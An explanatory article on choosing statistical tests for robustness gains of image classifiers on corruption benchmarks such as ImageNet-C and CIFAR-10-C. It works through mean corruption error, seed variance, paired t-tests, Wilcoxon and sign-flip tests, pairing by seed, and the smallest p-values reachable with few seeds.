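# Statistical tests for robustness gains across corruption benchmarks

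## Corruption benchmarks, random seeds and what counts as a gain

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "frog" or "truck" to a picture. Researchers normally measure its accuracy on clean photographs, but sensor noise in low light, camera movement, fog and compression often degrade everyday pictures. A corruption benchmark measures how much accuracy the classifier keeps on degraded pictures. It applies many kinds of corruption to a standard test set and averages the classifier's scores. When a new training method raises that average, its developers usually describe the method as more robust.

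The average also depends on chance, because training involves random choices and the same method produces a somewhat different network each time. Training also takes a lot of compute, so many comparisons use only three or five runs, or one. A statistical test helps to judge whether a rise of, say, half a point is more than those random choices alone would produce. The suitable test depends on how the benchmark works and on what would change if someone trained the networks again.

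### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the two standard benchmarks. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C starts from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Software applies 15 corruption types to every image. These types fall into four corruption groups, each of which also has one extra type.

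| Corruption group | The 15 standard types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Each corruption type has five severity levels, from barely noticeable to extreme, which makes 75 conditions for the standard types and 95 with the extra ones.

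Every combination of corruption and severity uses the same photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich's data record *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019) states that the first 10,000 images in a file are the test set at severity 1, that the last 10,000 are the same test set at severity 5, and that a single label file serves for all of them. ImageNet-C likewise holds 3.75 million corrupted images but only 50,000 different photographs. The corruptions are partly random, since every foggy image has its own fog cloud, but the published files fix the result, so any two classifiers tested on them receive exactly the same pixels.

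Papers that use the same benchmark do not always test the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied the four extra types for tuning, so that researchers would not fit their methods to the 15 test types. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) nevertheless averages CIFAR-10-C accuracy over all 19, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses 15 types at severity 5 only. Papers also group the types differently. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) puts brightness under weather, while *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) puts it under digital. A comparison between two methods needs the same types and severities for both, and a comparison by group also needs the same grouping.

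### Corruption error and its hidden weights

The simplest summary of a benchmark is the plain average of accuracy, or of error, over all conditions. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed something slightly different. Some corruption types are harder than others, so they divide the classifier's error on each type by the error of a fixed reference model, AlexNet, an early neural network for images. With $E_{c,v}$ for the percentage of images the classifier gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $v$, the corruption error is

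$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{v=1}^{5} E_{c,v}}{\sum_{v=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,v}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of $\text{CE}_c$ over the 15 types, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. The measure is still in use: Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report mCE in their main results, although they switch to plain accuracy on ImageNet-C when they test the parts of their method separately.

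Dividing by a reference model's error changes how much each corruption type counts. AlexNet's error, averaged over severities, is 88.6% on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness. In an invented benchmark with only those two types, a new method's error is 5 points lower than the old method's on noise and 4 points higher on brightness.

| | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, error (%) | 70 | 32 | 51.0 |
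| New method, error (%) | 65 | 36 | 50.5 |
| Baseline, corruption error | 79.0 | 56.6 | 67.8 |
| New method, corruption error | 73.4 | 63.7 | 68.5 |

The new method is half a point better on plain error but 0.7 worse on mCE. One point of error on brightness moves the mCE about 1.6 times as far as one point on Gaussian noise (88.6 / 56.5). Neither weighting is wrong, but researchers who choose between them after seeing the results can decide which method wins.

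A classifier can also have a lower mCE simply because it is more accurate on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative mCE, which subtracts the error on clean images, for both the classifier and AlexNet, before dividing. The two measures can disagree badly, so a claim that a classifier is "more robust" can't be tested until the score is specified. AlexNet scores 100 on both measures, while ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but by the relative measure, corruption increases its error slightly more than it increases AlexNet's.

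### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random number generator. The training program uses that generator to set the network's initial weights, shuffle the training images, and augment them with random flips, crops and other alterations. Changing the seed changes all of these and produces a different trained network, while the corrupted test images stay the same.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, defines a training configuration as everything necessary for training apart from the seed: the dataset, the network architecture, the optimisation algorithm and its settings. Under this definition, a method has a distribution of scores, and each run draws one value from it. Jordan trained one small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and the most and least accurate fully trained networks differed by 1.4 percentage points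 on clean images. The true gain of a new method is the difference between its mean score and the baseline's, and three or five runs only estimate those means.

Varying the seed does not capture every source of variation in a result. Some software libraries carry out low-level operations in a slightly unpredictable way because this is faster, so two runs with the same seed may differ. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) points out that users cannot control this behaviour with a seed but can switch it off, which slows the library tested there by around 15%. A larger omission is the variation from the training data and the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treat both as sources of randomness in a benchmark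 result and recommend varying them as well. Most corruption papers vary at most the seed, so their results apply to a method with one training set and one choice of hyperparameters.

### The grid of paired differences

Suppose researchers train the baseline and the new method with the same list of seeds and test every network on every corruption type. Let $A_{c,v,s}$ be the accuracy, in per cent, of the network from seed $s$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $v$. Averaging over severities and subtracting gives one paired difference for each combination of corruption type and seed:

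$$d_{cs} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{v=1}^{5}\left(A^{\text{new}}_{c,v,s} - A^{\text{baseline}}_{c,v,s}\right)$$

A positive $d_{cs}$ means the new method did better. With error instead of accuracy, the signs reverse. Fifteen corruption types and five seeds give 75 such differences. The invented grid below is smaller for readability, with one corruption type from each group and three seeds.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
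|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +2.1 | −0.3 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Motion blur | +1.4 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Fog | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| JPEG compression | +1.2 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Mean | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.85 | +0.55 |

A typical paper would report the figure in the bottom right corner, an average gain of 0.55 points. The right-hand column gives the average gain on each corruption type. The bottom row gives the average gain for each pair of trained networks and looks less reassuring, because one of the three pairs shows a loss. All four negative entries are in the column for seed 2. Entries in a column come from the same two networks and tend to rise and fall together, so the twelve entries may not be twelve independent pieces of evidence.

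The same grid works for mCE if we divide each row by the reference model's average error on that corruption type before taking means. The rows then have unequal weights, as in the noise and brightness example, and the columns still represent training runs.

Pairing works better for images than for seeds. Both networks in a cell classify the same corrupted images, so an unusually hard set affects both. But if the new method changes the architecture or the augmentation, the same seed no longer gives the same initial weights or the same sequence of altered images, and two runs labelled "seed 2" may have little else in common. If a paper compares several runs of the new method with one published figure for the baseline, the results cannot be paired in a grid.

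### The vocabulary of testing

The null hypothesis here is that the true gain is zero. A test compares the observed differences with what chance alone would tend to produce if that were true.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true gain. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the two methods were equally good, about 3 in 100 repetitions of the whole experiment, each with new training runs, would show a difference at least as large as the one observed. It is not the probability that the new method is useless, because that also depends on how often new methods work, which the calculation leaves out.

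Researchers usually declare a gain when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, most often 0.05. The false positive rate, or type I error rate, is how often a test declares a gain when there is none. A threshold of 0.05 keeps that rate at 5% or less if the test's assumptions hold. Otherwise the rate can be much higher, though the reported p-values look no different. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) compared five tests experimentally and warned against two widely used ones because of their high false positive rates.

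Power is how often a test detects a true gain of a given size. It rises with the size of the gain and the number of independent repetitions, and falls as scores become more variable. An experiment with 40% power to detect a one-point gain will miss 60% of true gains of that size, so a non-significant result is weak evidence about whether the method works.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true score or the true gain. If its assumptions hold, the procedure for computing a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, for example, reports the mean over five seeds plus or minus $1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt{5}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores across seeds. If that standard deviation were 0.5 points, the interval would extend 0.44 points either side of the mean. This interval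 describes one method's score. A claim of improvement requires an interval for the difference between two methods, and their separate intervals can overlap even when every paired difference is clearly positive.

### Three questions about one table of scores

"The true gain is zero" is still ambiguous, because "true" can refer to different things. Readers of a results table may want to know any of the following, and often do not say which.

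**Is this trained model better than that one?** This question matters to someone choosing a finished network to download. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one robust accuracy for each trained model in its CIFAR-10-C table, where the top two are tied at 92.78%. The weights are already fixed, so other seeds don't matter for this comparison. The test photographs could have been different, so the comparison needs repetition over images.

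Papers that propose a training method usually claim that it is better on these 15 corruptions. Testing that claim requires several training runs per method, however many images each network classifies. In the invented grid, the new method's network is better on average for seed 1 and worse for seed 2. Both results could be correct and precisely measured for those networks without showing whether the method itself is better.

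**Is it better on corruptions in general?** Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted to approximate how often each occurs in the real world, and they expected progress on their varied benchmark to indicate general gains. Wang and colleagues consider the types in ImageNet-C and its CIFAR version, CIFAR-C, insufficient to represent all the variation in real images. A second set of corruptions can give a different answer. When Yang and colleagues added their technique to AugMix, an established augmentation method, the mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 72.8 to 68.1. Other researchers chose the ten types in ImageNet-C̄ to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and on that benchmark the mCE rose from 74.8 to 75.4. The rise is small and may be chance, but there is no sign of the 4.7-point improvement. More seeds on the original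 15 types would not have revealed this, so answering the question requires repeating the comparison on other corruption types.

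## What the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test assume

Repeating a comparison over images, training runs or corruption types gives a list of paired differences $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n$, one per repetition. Two tests can turn this list into a p-value. The paired t-test uses the sizes of the differences, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses only their signs and their order of size. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) cites surveys of search-engine research in which about 65% of papers used the t-test and 25% used Wilcoxon. A common rule misdescribes both tests by recommending the t-test if the scores look normal and Wilcoxon, supposedly free of assumptions, if they don't.

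In an invented example, researchers train six pairs of networks, one pair per seed, and average each pair's difference over all corruption types. The new method's gains are 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points.

### The t statistic

Suppose the differences are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) whose mean is the true gain and whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. Their average $\bar d$ is then also normal, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the true gain is zero, $\bar d$ divided by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the p-value comes straight from a table. In practice nobody knows $\sigma$. In 1908 the statistician William Gosset, writing as "Student", replaced it with the standard deviation $s$ of the observed differences:

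$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2$$

With few differences, $s$ is often too small by chance, which makes $t$ too large. Student's t distribution allows for this by having heavier tails than the normal curve. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom. There are $n-1$ of these because the deviations from the average sum to zero, so any $n-1$ of them determine the last. For a two-sided p-value below 0.05, the absolute value of the test statistic must exceed 2.57 with five degrees of freedom, compared with 1.96 if $\sigma$ were known.

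The six gains have a mean of 0.867 and a standard deviation of 0.622, so the standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.254. That gives $t = 3.41$ and $p \approx 0.019$.

The paired t-test assumes that the differences between the two methods' scores are normally distributed, but the scores themselves can have any shape. Normality of the differences matters only because it makes their average normal. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent differences is close to normal for almost any distribution with a finite variance, so the t-test becomes more accurate as $n$ grows. Urbano reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that five apply the normality assumption to the scores themselves and only two identify the average as what matters. The paired test also doesn't require the two methods' scores to have equal variance, since it uses only the differences.

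### Ranks and sign patterns

For the Wilcoxon test, we arrange the differences by absolute size and number them from the smallest upwards.

| Gain | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The ranks of the positive gains add up to $W^+ = 20$ and those of the negative gains to $W^- = 1$. The two sums always total $n(n+1)/2$, which is 21 here.

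If the differences are independent and each comes from a distribution symmetric around zero, a difference of size 1.5 was as likely to be −1.5 as +1.5, and the same goes for the other five. The six differences therefore have $2^6 = 64$ equally likely sign patterns. Exactly one pattern gives $W^- = 0$ and one gives $W^- = 1$. Their mirror images are equally extreme in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/64 = 0.0625. Apart from symmetry, the calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions.

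For longer lists of differences, $W^+$ is approximately normal under the same hypothesis, with mean $n(n+1)/4$ and variance $n(n+1)(2n+1)/24$. The approximation is poor for six differences, where it gives $z = 1.99$ and a p-value of about 0.046, while the exact p-value is above 0.05. The exact table does not hold when there are ties or zeros, and Urbano notes that programs then use the normal approximation, which the user may not notice. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, advises against rounding differences to one or two decimals, since the resulting ties reduce power. Differences computed from accuracies in a printed table are already rounded.

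### The sign-flip test as the link

The same 64 sign patterns can be used to test the mean. A sign-flip test computes the mean of the differences under every pattern and counts how many of these means are at least as far from zero as the observed one. The six gains sum to 5.2, and their absolute sizes sum to 5.8. Only the observed pattern and the all-positive pattern give a sum of 5.2 or more. Their mirror images are equally far below zero, so four patterns count and the p-value is again 4/64 = 0.0625.

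Wilcoxon's test follows this procedure but replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks, as Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007) explain in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. The sign test is simpler and counts only the wins. With five wins out of six, its two-sided p-value is 0.22.

The t-test has a connection to the same procedure, although its formula hides it. Write $S$ for the sum of the differences and $Q$ for the sum of their squares. Then

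$$t^2 = \frac{(n-1)\,S^2}{nQ - S^2}$$

Reversing the signs of some differences can change their sum $S$ but not their sum of squares $Q$, so $t$ moves further from zero exactly when the mean does. A sign-flip test on $t$ therefore gives the same p-value as one on the mean. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) uses this fact in its own setting. The paired t-test and the sign-flip test on the mean rank the sign patterns in the same order. They differ only in the reference distribution, which is Student's t distribution for the paired t-test and the distribution over all $2^n$ sign patterns for the sign-flip test.

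Sign-flip distributions require weaker assumptions than Student's $t$ distribution. Pinelis, in *Student's t-test without symmetry conditions*, follows the statistician Bradley Efron in observing that a variable symmetric about zero is equally likely to be positive or negative, given its absolute value. Under symmetry, the reference distribution for a statistic like $t$ is therefore a mixture of sign-flip distributions. If the data are also normal, this mixture is Student's $t$ distribution.

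Ronald Fisher introduced the sign-flip test in 1935 to answer critics who objected to the t-test's assumption of normality. The sign-flip test replaces normality with a milder requirement, symmetry about the mean (*Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion*, 2025). Fisher used Charles Darwin's height measurements for 15 pairs of maize plants, with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant in each pair (reprinted in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). The 15 differences have 32,768 possible sign patterns, and Fisher's two-sided p-value was 5.267% (*Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests*, 2022). On the same heights, the t-test gives 4.97% and the Wilcoxon test gives 4.1%. Fisher took close agreement between the sign-flip test and the t-test as a reason to trust the t-test.

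The six gains fail Fisher's check because the t-test's p-value of 0.019 is not close to the 0.0625 obtained from the sign patterns. If the gains come from a normal distribution, 0.019 is correct, but it depends on information from the normal assumption that six numbers alone can't provide. Otherwise, there is no particular reason to believe the 0.019. Part of the gap arises because the 64 possible sign patterns allow only a few different p-values, none below 0.031.

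Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a test exact when its false positive rate equals the chosen threshold, and conservative when the rate is lower. Under independence and symmetry, sign-flip tests are exact at the thresholds that the sign patterns allow and conservative at thresholds in between. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) states the condition more generally, for independent variables that are symmetric around a common mean but need not have identical distributions. This matters for corruption types because gains on noise may vary far more than gains on brightness, while the usual derivation of the t-test assumes one $\sigma$ for all differences.

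A computer can check every pattern for 15 or 20 differences. Fifty differences have about $10^{15}$ patterns, so Smucker and colleagues drew 100,000 at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, uses 10,000 random draws and no t-tests. It counts the observed pattern as one of the draws, so the p-value can't be exactly zero.

### How a larger gain weakens the t-test

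Suppose the third pair of networks had shown a gain of 6.0 points instead of 1.5, with every other number unchanged. The new method would look better.

| Test | With a gain of 1.5 | With a gain of 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | t = 3.41, p ≈ 0.019 | t = 1.79, p ≈ 0.13 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | p = 0.0625 | p = 0.0625 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | p = 0.0625 | p = 0.0625 |
| Sign test | p = 0.22 | p = 0.22 |

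The average gain nearly doubles, from 0.87 to 1.62 points, but the standard deviation grows by a factor of 3.6, from 0.62 to 2.21, so $t$ falls. With the other five gains fixed, $t$ is largest when the remaining gain is about 1.13, so the original 1.5 was already slightly too high to maximize it. If that gain grew without limit, $t$ would approach 1 and the p-value would approach about 0.36, because a single huge value $x$ makes both the mean and the standard error close to $x/n$.

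A single large gain can weaken the paired t-test's evidence of improvement because it raises the estimated standard deviation. This is reasonable if the differences are normal. Five values between −0.3 and 1.2 and one of 6.0 would then suggest a large $\sigma$, and six draws from such a wide distribution give only a rough estimate of its centre. If the distribution instead has a long tail on the side of gains, the t-test still counts the large gain as noise and can miss a real improvement.

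Raising the difference from 1.5 to 6.0 does not change Wilcoxon's p-value because the rank stays the same. The sign-flip test on the mean uses the new size, but the same two sign patterns and their mirror images remain the most extreme. The extra 4.5 points therefore add no evidence of a gain under either test, although the average that a paper would report has nearly doubled.

### Mean, median and symmetry

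The t-test concerns the mean of the differences. The Wilcoxon test strictly tests whether their distribution is symmetric around zero, which many accounts leave out. By Urbano's count, 18 of the 25 textbooks describe non-parametric methods, which include the Wilcoxon test, as making no assumptions, usually about distributions. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, likewise write that non-parametric tests need no assumption about the type of distribution, but their description of Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, the version for unpaired data, requires both distributions to have the same shape and spread.

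All these tests require the differences to be independent. The 64 sign patterns are equally likely only if the sign of one difference doesn't help predict the sign of another. If the differences between two networks on fog, frost and snow all rise and fall together, their signs are closer to one coin toss than to three, and ranking the differences doesn't correct for this.

The Wilcoxon test's symmetry assumption holds automatically if the new method and the baseline have the same distribution of scores and their runs are interchangeable. Swapping the labels then changes nothing, so the difference between their scores is symmetric around zero, even if the scores are skewed. A small Wilcoxon p-value is therefore good evidence that the methods differ in some way. It is not enough to show a gain on average, because two methods can have equal averages and still differ. For instance, one may occasionally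 fail badly, and then the differences need not be symmetric.

Another way of counting $W^+$ shows what the test responds to in such cases. When there are no ties or zeros, $W^+$ is the number of pairs of differences whose average is positive, including each difference paired with itself. The six gains form 21 pairs, and only the −0.3 paired with itself has a negative average, so $W^+ = 20$. With enough data, the test therefore detects any distribution in which two randomly drawn differences have a positive sum with probability other than one half, which is the condition *Multivariate Symmetry* (2023) states. The median of these pair averages is called the pseudomedian. It equals the mean and the median when the distribution is symmetric, but in a skewed distribution it can have the opposite sign from the mean.

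### A method that mainly helps with noise

Corruption benchmarks can easily produce skewed differences. Suppose a new method gains about 6 points on each of the three noise types and loses about 1.5 on each of the other twelve corruptions, so that the average gain is zero. The Wilcoxon test gives the noise types ranks 13, 14 and 15, so $W^+$ is 42 and $W^-$ is 78, whereas each would average 60 if the differences were symmetric about zero.

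With 15 types, this imbalance is only about one standard deviation, too small to be significant. With 100 types in the same proportions, 20 gaining and 80 losing, $W^+$ would be 1,810 against an expected 2,525. That is about 2.5 standard deviations too low, so the Wilcoxon test would show the new method as significantly worse, although its average gain is still exactly zero. This happens because two types drawn at random have a positive sum only 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), and the test is more likely to detect this with more data. With the signs reversed, a method that helps slightly with most corruptions and badly harms a few would test as significantly better. In Urbano's simulations, the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate under skew also rises with sample size.

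The t-test has the opposite weakness, because skew makes it unreliable in small samples but matters less in large ones. The sample mean and sample standard deviation are independent when the differences are normal, but not when they are skewed. If five corruption types are drawn at random from a large collection with the proportions above, about a third of draws (0.8⁵ = 0.33) contain no noise type. The five differences then all lie near −1.5 with hardly any spread, so $t$ is far below zero and the result is a significant loss, even though the true average is zero. With 15 types, the chance of drawing no noise type is 3.5%. These proportions are extreme, but milder skew distorts the test in the same direction.

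Testing for normality first does not help much. Demšar notes the irony that normal differences matter most in small samples, where standard checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test have little power to detect departures from normality. The problem is worse for draws without a noise type. They contain no trace of the long tail, so no check could detect it, and they are also the draws that mislead the t-test. If a check does detect skew and the researcher switches to the Wilcoxon test, that test's assumption of symmetric differences has also failed.

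The sign-flip test on the mean is exact only under symmetry, but it tolerates skew better than Wilcoxon as $n$ grows. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that its false positive rate approaches the intended rate when the contributions have mean zero, even if they are not symmetric. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* proves a similar result, provided no single contribution keeps a substantial share of the total variance. One corruption type with highly variable gains could violate that condition. In small-sample simulations, *Matching Estimators with Few Treated and Many Control Observations* (2019) found too many false positives only under very strong asymmetry, and fewer than with a conventional large-sample test.

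If each difference comes from one seed and is averaged over corruption types, a large gain on noise raises all the differences and need not skew them. Any skew would then have to come from variation between training runs, such as an occasional failure.

### Demšar's case against the t-test, and the reply

Machine learning researchers prefer the Wilcoxon test in good part because Demšar recommended it for comparing two classifiers over many data sets. Each data set counts as one repetition in that comparison, and the typical collection mixed quite different problems, such as diagnosing breast cancer and recognising edible mushrooms. Demšar raised three objections to using the t-test in this setting.

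Demšar objected that the t-test makes sense only if differences on different data sets are commensurable. A gain of one point on a hard problem may not mean the same as a gain of one point on an easy one, and if the differences don't share a scale, neither their average nor a test of it means much. The Wilcoxon test still gives larger differences more weight, but ignores how much larger they are. Demšar also objected that with fewer than about 30 data sets, the t-test needs the differences to be normally distributed, and nothing about these problems guarantees that. The last objection is that an unusually good result on one data set can dominate the average and also inflate the standard error, as the gain of 6.0 did above.

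Demšar's worked example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 14 data sets. The Wilcoxon rank sums are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant at the 0.05 level because the smaller sum is no more than 21. The paired t-test on the same data also finds a significant difference, with $t = 2.85$ and $p \approx 0.014$.

The commensurability objection is weaker for corruption benchmarks. All corruption types use the same photographs, classes and measure, and Demšar makes an exception for averages over related problems. The mCE also sets an explicit scale by dividing by AlexNet's errors. Researchers may dispute that scale, but the Wilcoxon test also depends on a choice of scale because it ranks differences by size. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise and brightness, the noise difference ranks higher in percentage points, but the brightness difference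 ranks higher after division by AlexNet's errors, which changes $W^+$.

Whether the outlier objection applies depends on what the researchers want to claim. Demšar suggests that people generally prefer a classifier that behaves well on as many problems as possible. That is a sensible aim, but a lower mCE doesn't show that a classifier achieves it. Someone who reports mCE accepts that a large gain on noise can make up for small losses elsewhere, so a test that discards the sizes of the gains evaluates a different claim. Smucker and colleagues give the general rule that a test should use the same statistic the researcher reports. Researchers who care about how many corruptions improve can report and test that number instead.

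Their example shows how much the choice of test can matter. They compared two search systems on 50 queries, using average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks relevant documents. System A averaged 0.258 and system B 0.206, with A ahead on 29 queries. The sign-flip test on the mean gave a p-value of 0.014 and the t-test 0.015, but Wilcoxon gave 0.056 and the sign test 0.32. Over 11,986 pairs of systems, the p-values from the t-test and the sign-flip test typically differed by 0.007, while Wilcoxon's differed from either by 0.153. The normality objection to the t-test therefore had little practical importance for these data, with 50 differences. That result doesn't carry over to five or fifteen differences, but the sign-flip test doesn't assume normality and still tests the mean.

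Search engine researchers still disagree about the Wilcoxon test. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019) found that it had more power than the t-test in simulated comparisons. Urbano suggests that those simulations favored the test because they generated both systems' results from one model whenever there was no true difference, which guarantees symmetric differences. Urbano found marked skew in 53,703 real comparisons of search systems and therefore wants the field to abandon the test. That evidence does not apply to training runs of image classifiers, whose differences may well be close to symmetric. If they are, Wilcoxon is valid, though less powerful than the t-test when the differences are also normal.

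### When pairing by seed helps

All the tests so far start from paired differences, although runs that share only a seed number may be pairs in name only. Let $\sigma_N$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the new method's and the baseline's scores across seeds, and $\rho$ the correlation between the scores of runs that share a seed. The variance of the average difference over $n$ seeds is

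$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_N\sigma_B}{n}$$

With separate seeds for each method, the last term disappears. If the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it. *FlowCred* (2026), a method for training video generators, uses the same formula when comparing candidates' rewards under shared seeds.

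Pairing can make an estimate much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. The correlations between matched outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the estimated effect was −0.039, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma paired the runs and from −0.097 to 0.018 when he treated them as independent. But the two policies differed only by one added instrument, and matched runs seemed to settle into the same broad tax regime. Two image classifiers with different architectures share much less, so the correlation between their matched results could be close to zero.

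A paired t-test on $n$ seeds has $n-1$ degrees of freedom, while an unpaired test on the same $2n$ runs can have up to $2(n-1)$ and therefore a lower critical value. Pairing must reduce the variance enough to make up for its higher critical value. Sharma's claim that pairing loses no efficiency at zero correlation is therefore true of the variance but not of the test. The table assumes equal and well-estimated standard deviations.

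| Seeds per method | Threshold for t, paired | Threshold for t, unpaired | Correlation needed for pairing to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.14 |

The usual alternative is Welch's t-test, which compares two separate lists of scores and doesn't assume that the methods are equally variable. With $n_N$ and $n_B$ runs,

$$t = \frac{\bar A_N - \bar A_B}{\sqrt{s_N^2/n_N + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

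where $\bar A_N$ and $\bar A_B$ are the average scores and $s_N$ and $s_B$ their standard deviations. A further formula sets the degrees of freedom, which for equal numbers of runs lie between $n-1$ and $2(n-1)$, depending on how unequal the variances are. Colas and colleagues treat reinforcement learning runs as unpaired from the start and list Welch's test among the suitable ones. It still needs nearly normal averages, and independence both within and between the two lists.

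The experiment's design is a better guide than the scores to whether to use a paired test or Welch's test. An observed correlation of 0.5 over five pairs is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.96, and running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false positive rate. Pairing has a good chance of helping if the two methods share an architecture, initial weights and the order of training images, and differ in one small component. If they share only the seed number, Welch's test is usually the better choice, though it is conservative when the paired scores are positively correlated and too lenient when they are negatively correlated. If a paper has five runs of the new method and three of the baseline, Welch's test can also use all eight, while pairing would discard two.

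## What three, five or ten seeds can show

Many robustness comparisons use only three or five seeds, and no choice of test can make up for having so few. Suppose researchers train both methods with each of $n$ seeds and average each pair's difference over all corruption types, which gives one number per seed. When $n$ is smaller, the lowest possible p-value is higher, and a gain must be larger before a test is likely to detect it.

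### The smallest possible p-value

With $n$ paired differences there are $2^n$ sign patterns, each with probability $1/2^n$ under the null hypothesis. The strongest possible result is that every seed favours the new method. Only the mirror image, in which every seed favours the baseline, is equally extreme, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

This limit applies to the sign-flip test on the mean, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test.

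| Seeds | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

With five seeds, these tests cannot reach p < 0.05, even if the new method gains 20 points on every seed. Six seeds are enough only if the new method wins on all six. With ten seeds, it can lose on a few and the Wilcoxon p-value will still be below 0.05, as long as the ranks of those seeds add up to 8 or less.

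Some researchers state this limit for their own experiments. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) studied which training images a classifier forgets during fine-tuning and tested whether showing fragile images more often improves accuracy. With their three seeds per sampling method, the Wilcoxon p-value cannot fall below 0.25, so they report the test "only for completeness" and base their conclusions on the t-test and other measures. Their smallest t-test p-value is 0.007, for a loss of 3.4 points on one score, while the Wilcoxon p-value for the same three differences is 0.25. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon test for comparisons with ten seeds but makes no significance claim for an experiment with five.

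*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) recommends claiming an improvement only if a sign-flip test gives $p < 0.05$ and a bootstrap interval lies above zero. This rule never declared a gain in Du's experiments with three seeds, which Du presents as useful caution about improvements of one or two points. But with three seeds, the rule would not declare a gain of 50 points either. Du expects it to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but the table shows that it needs at least six.

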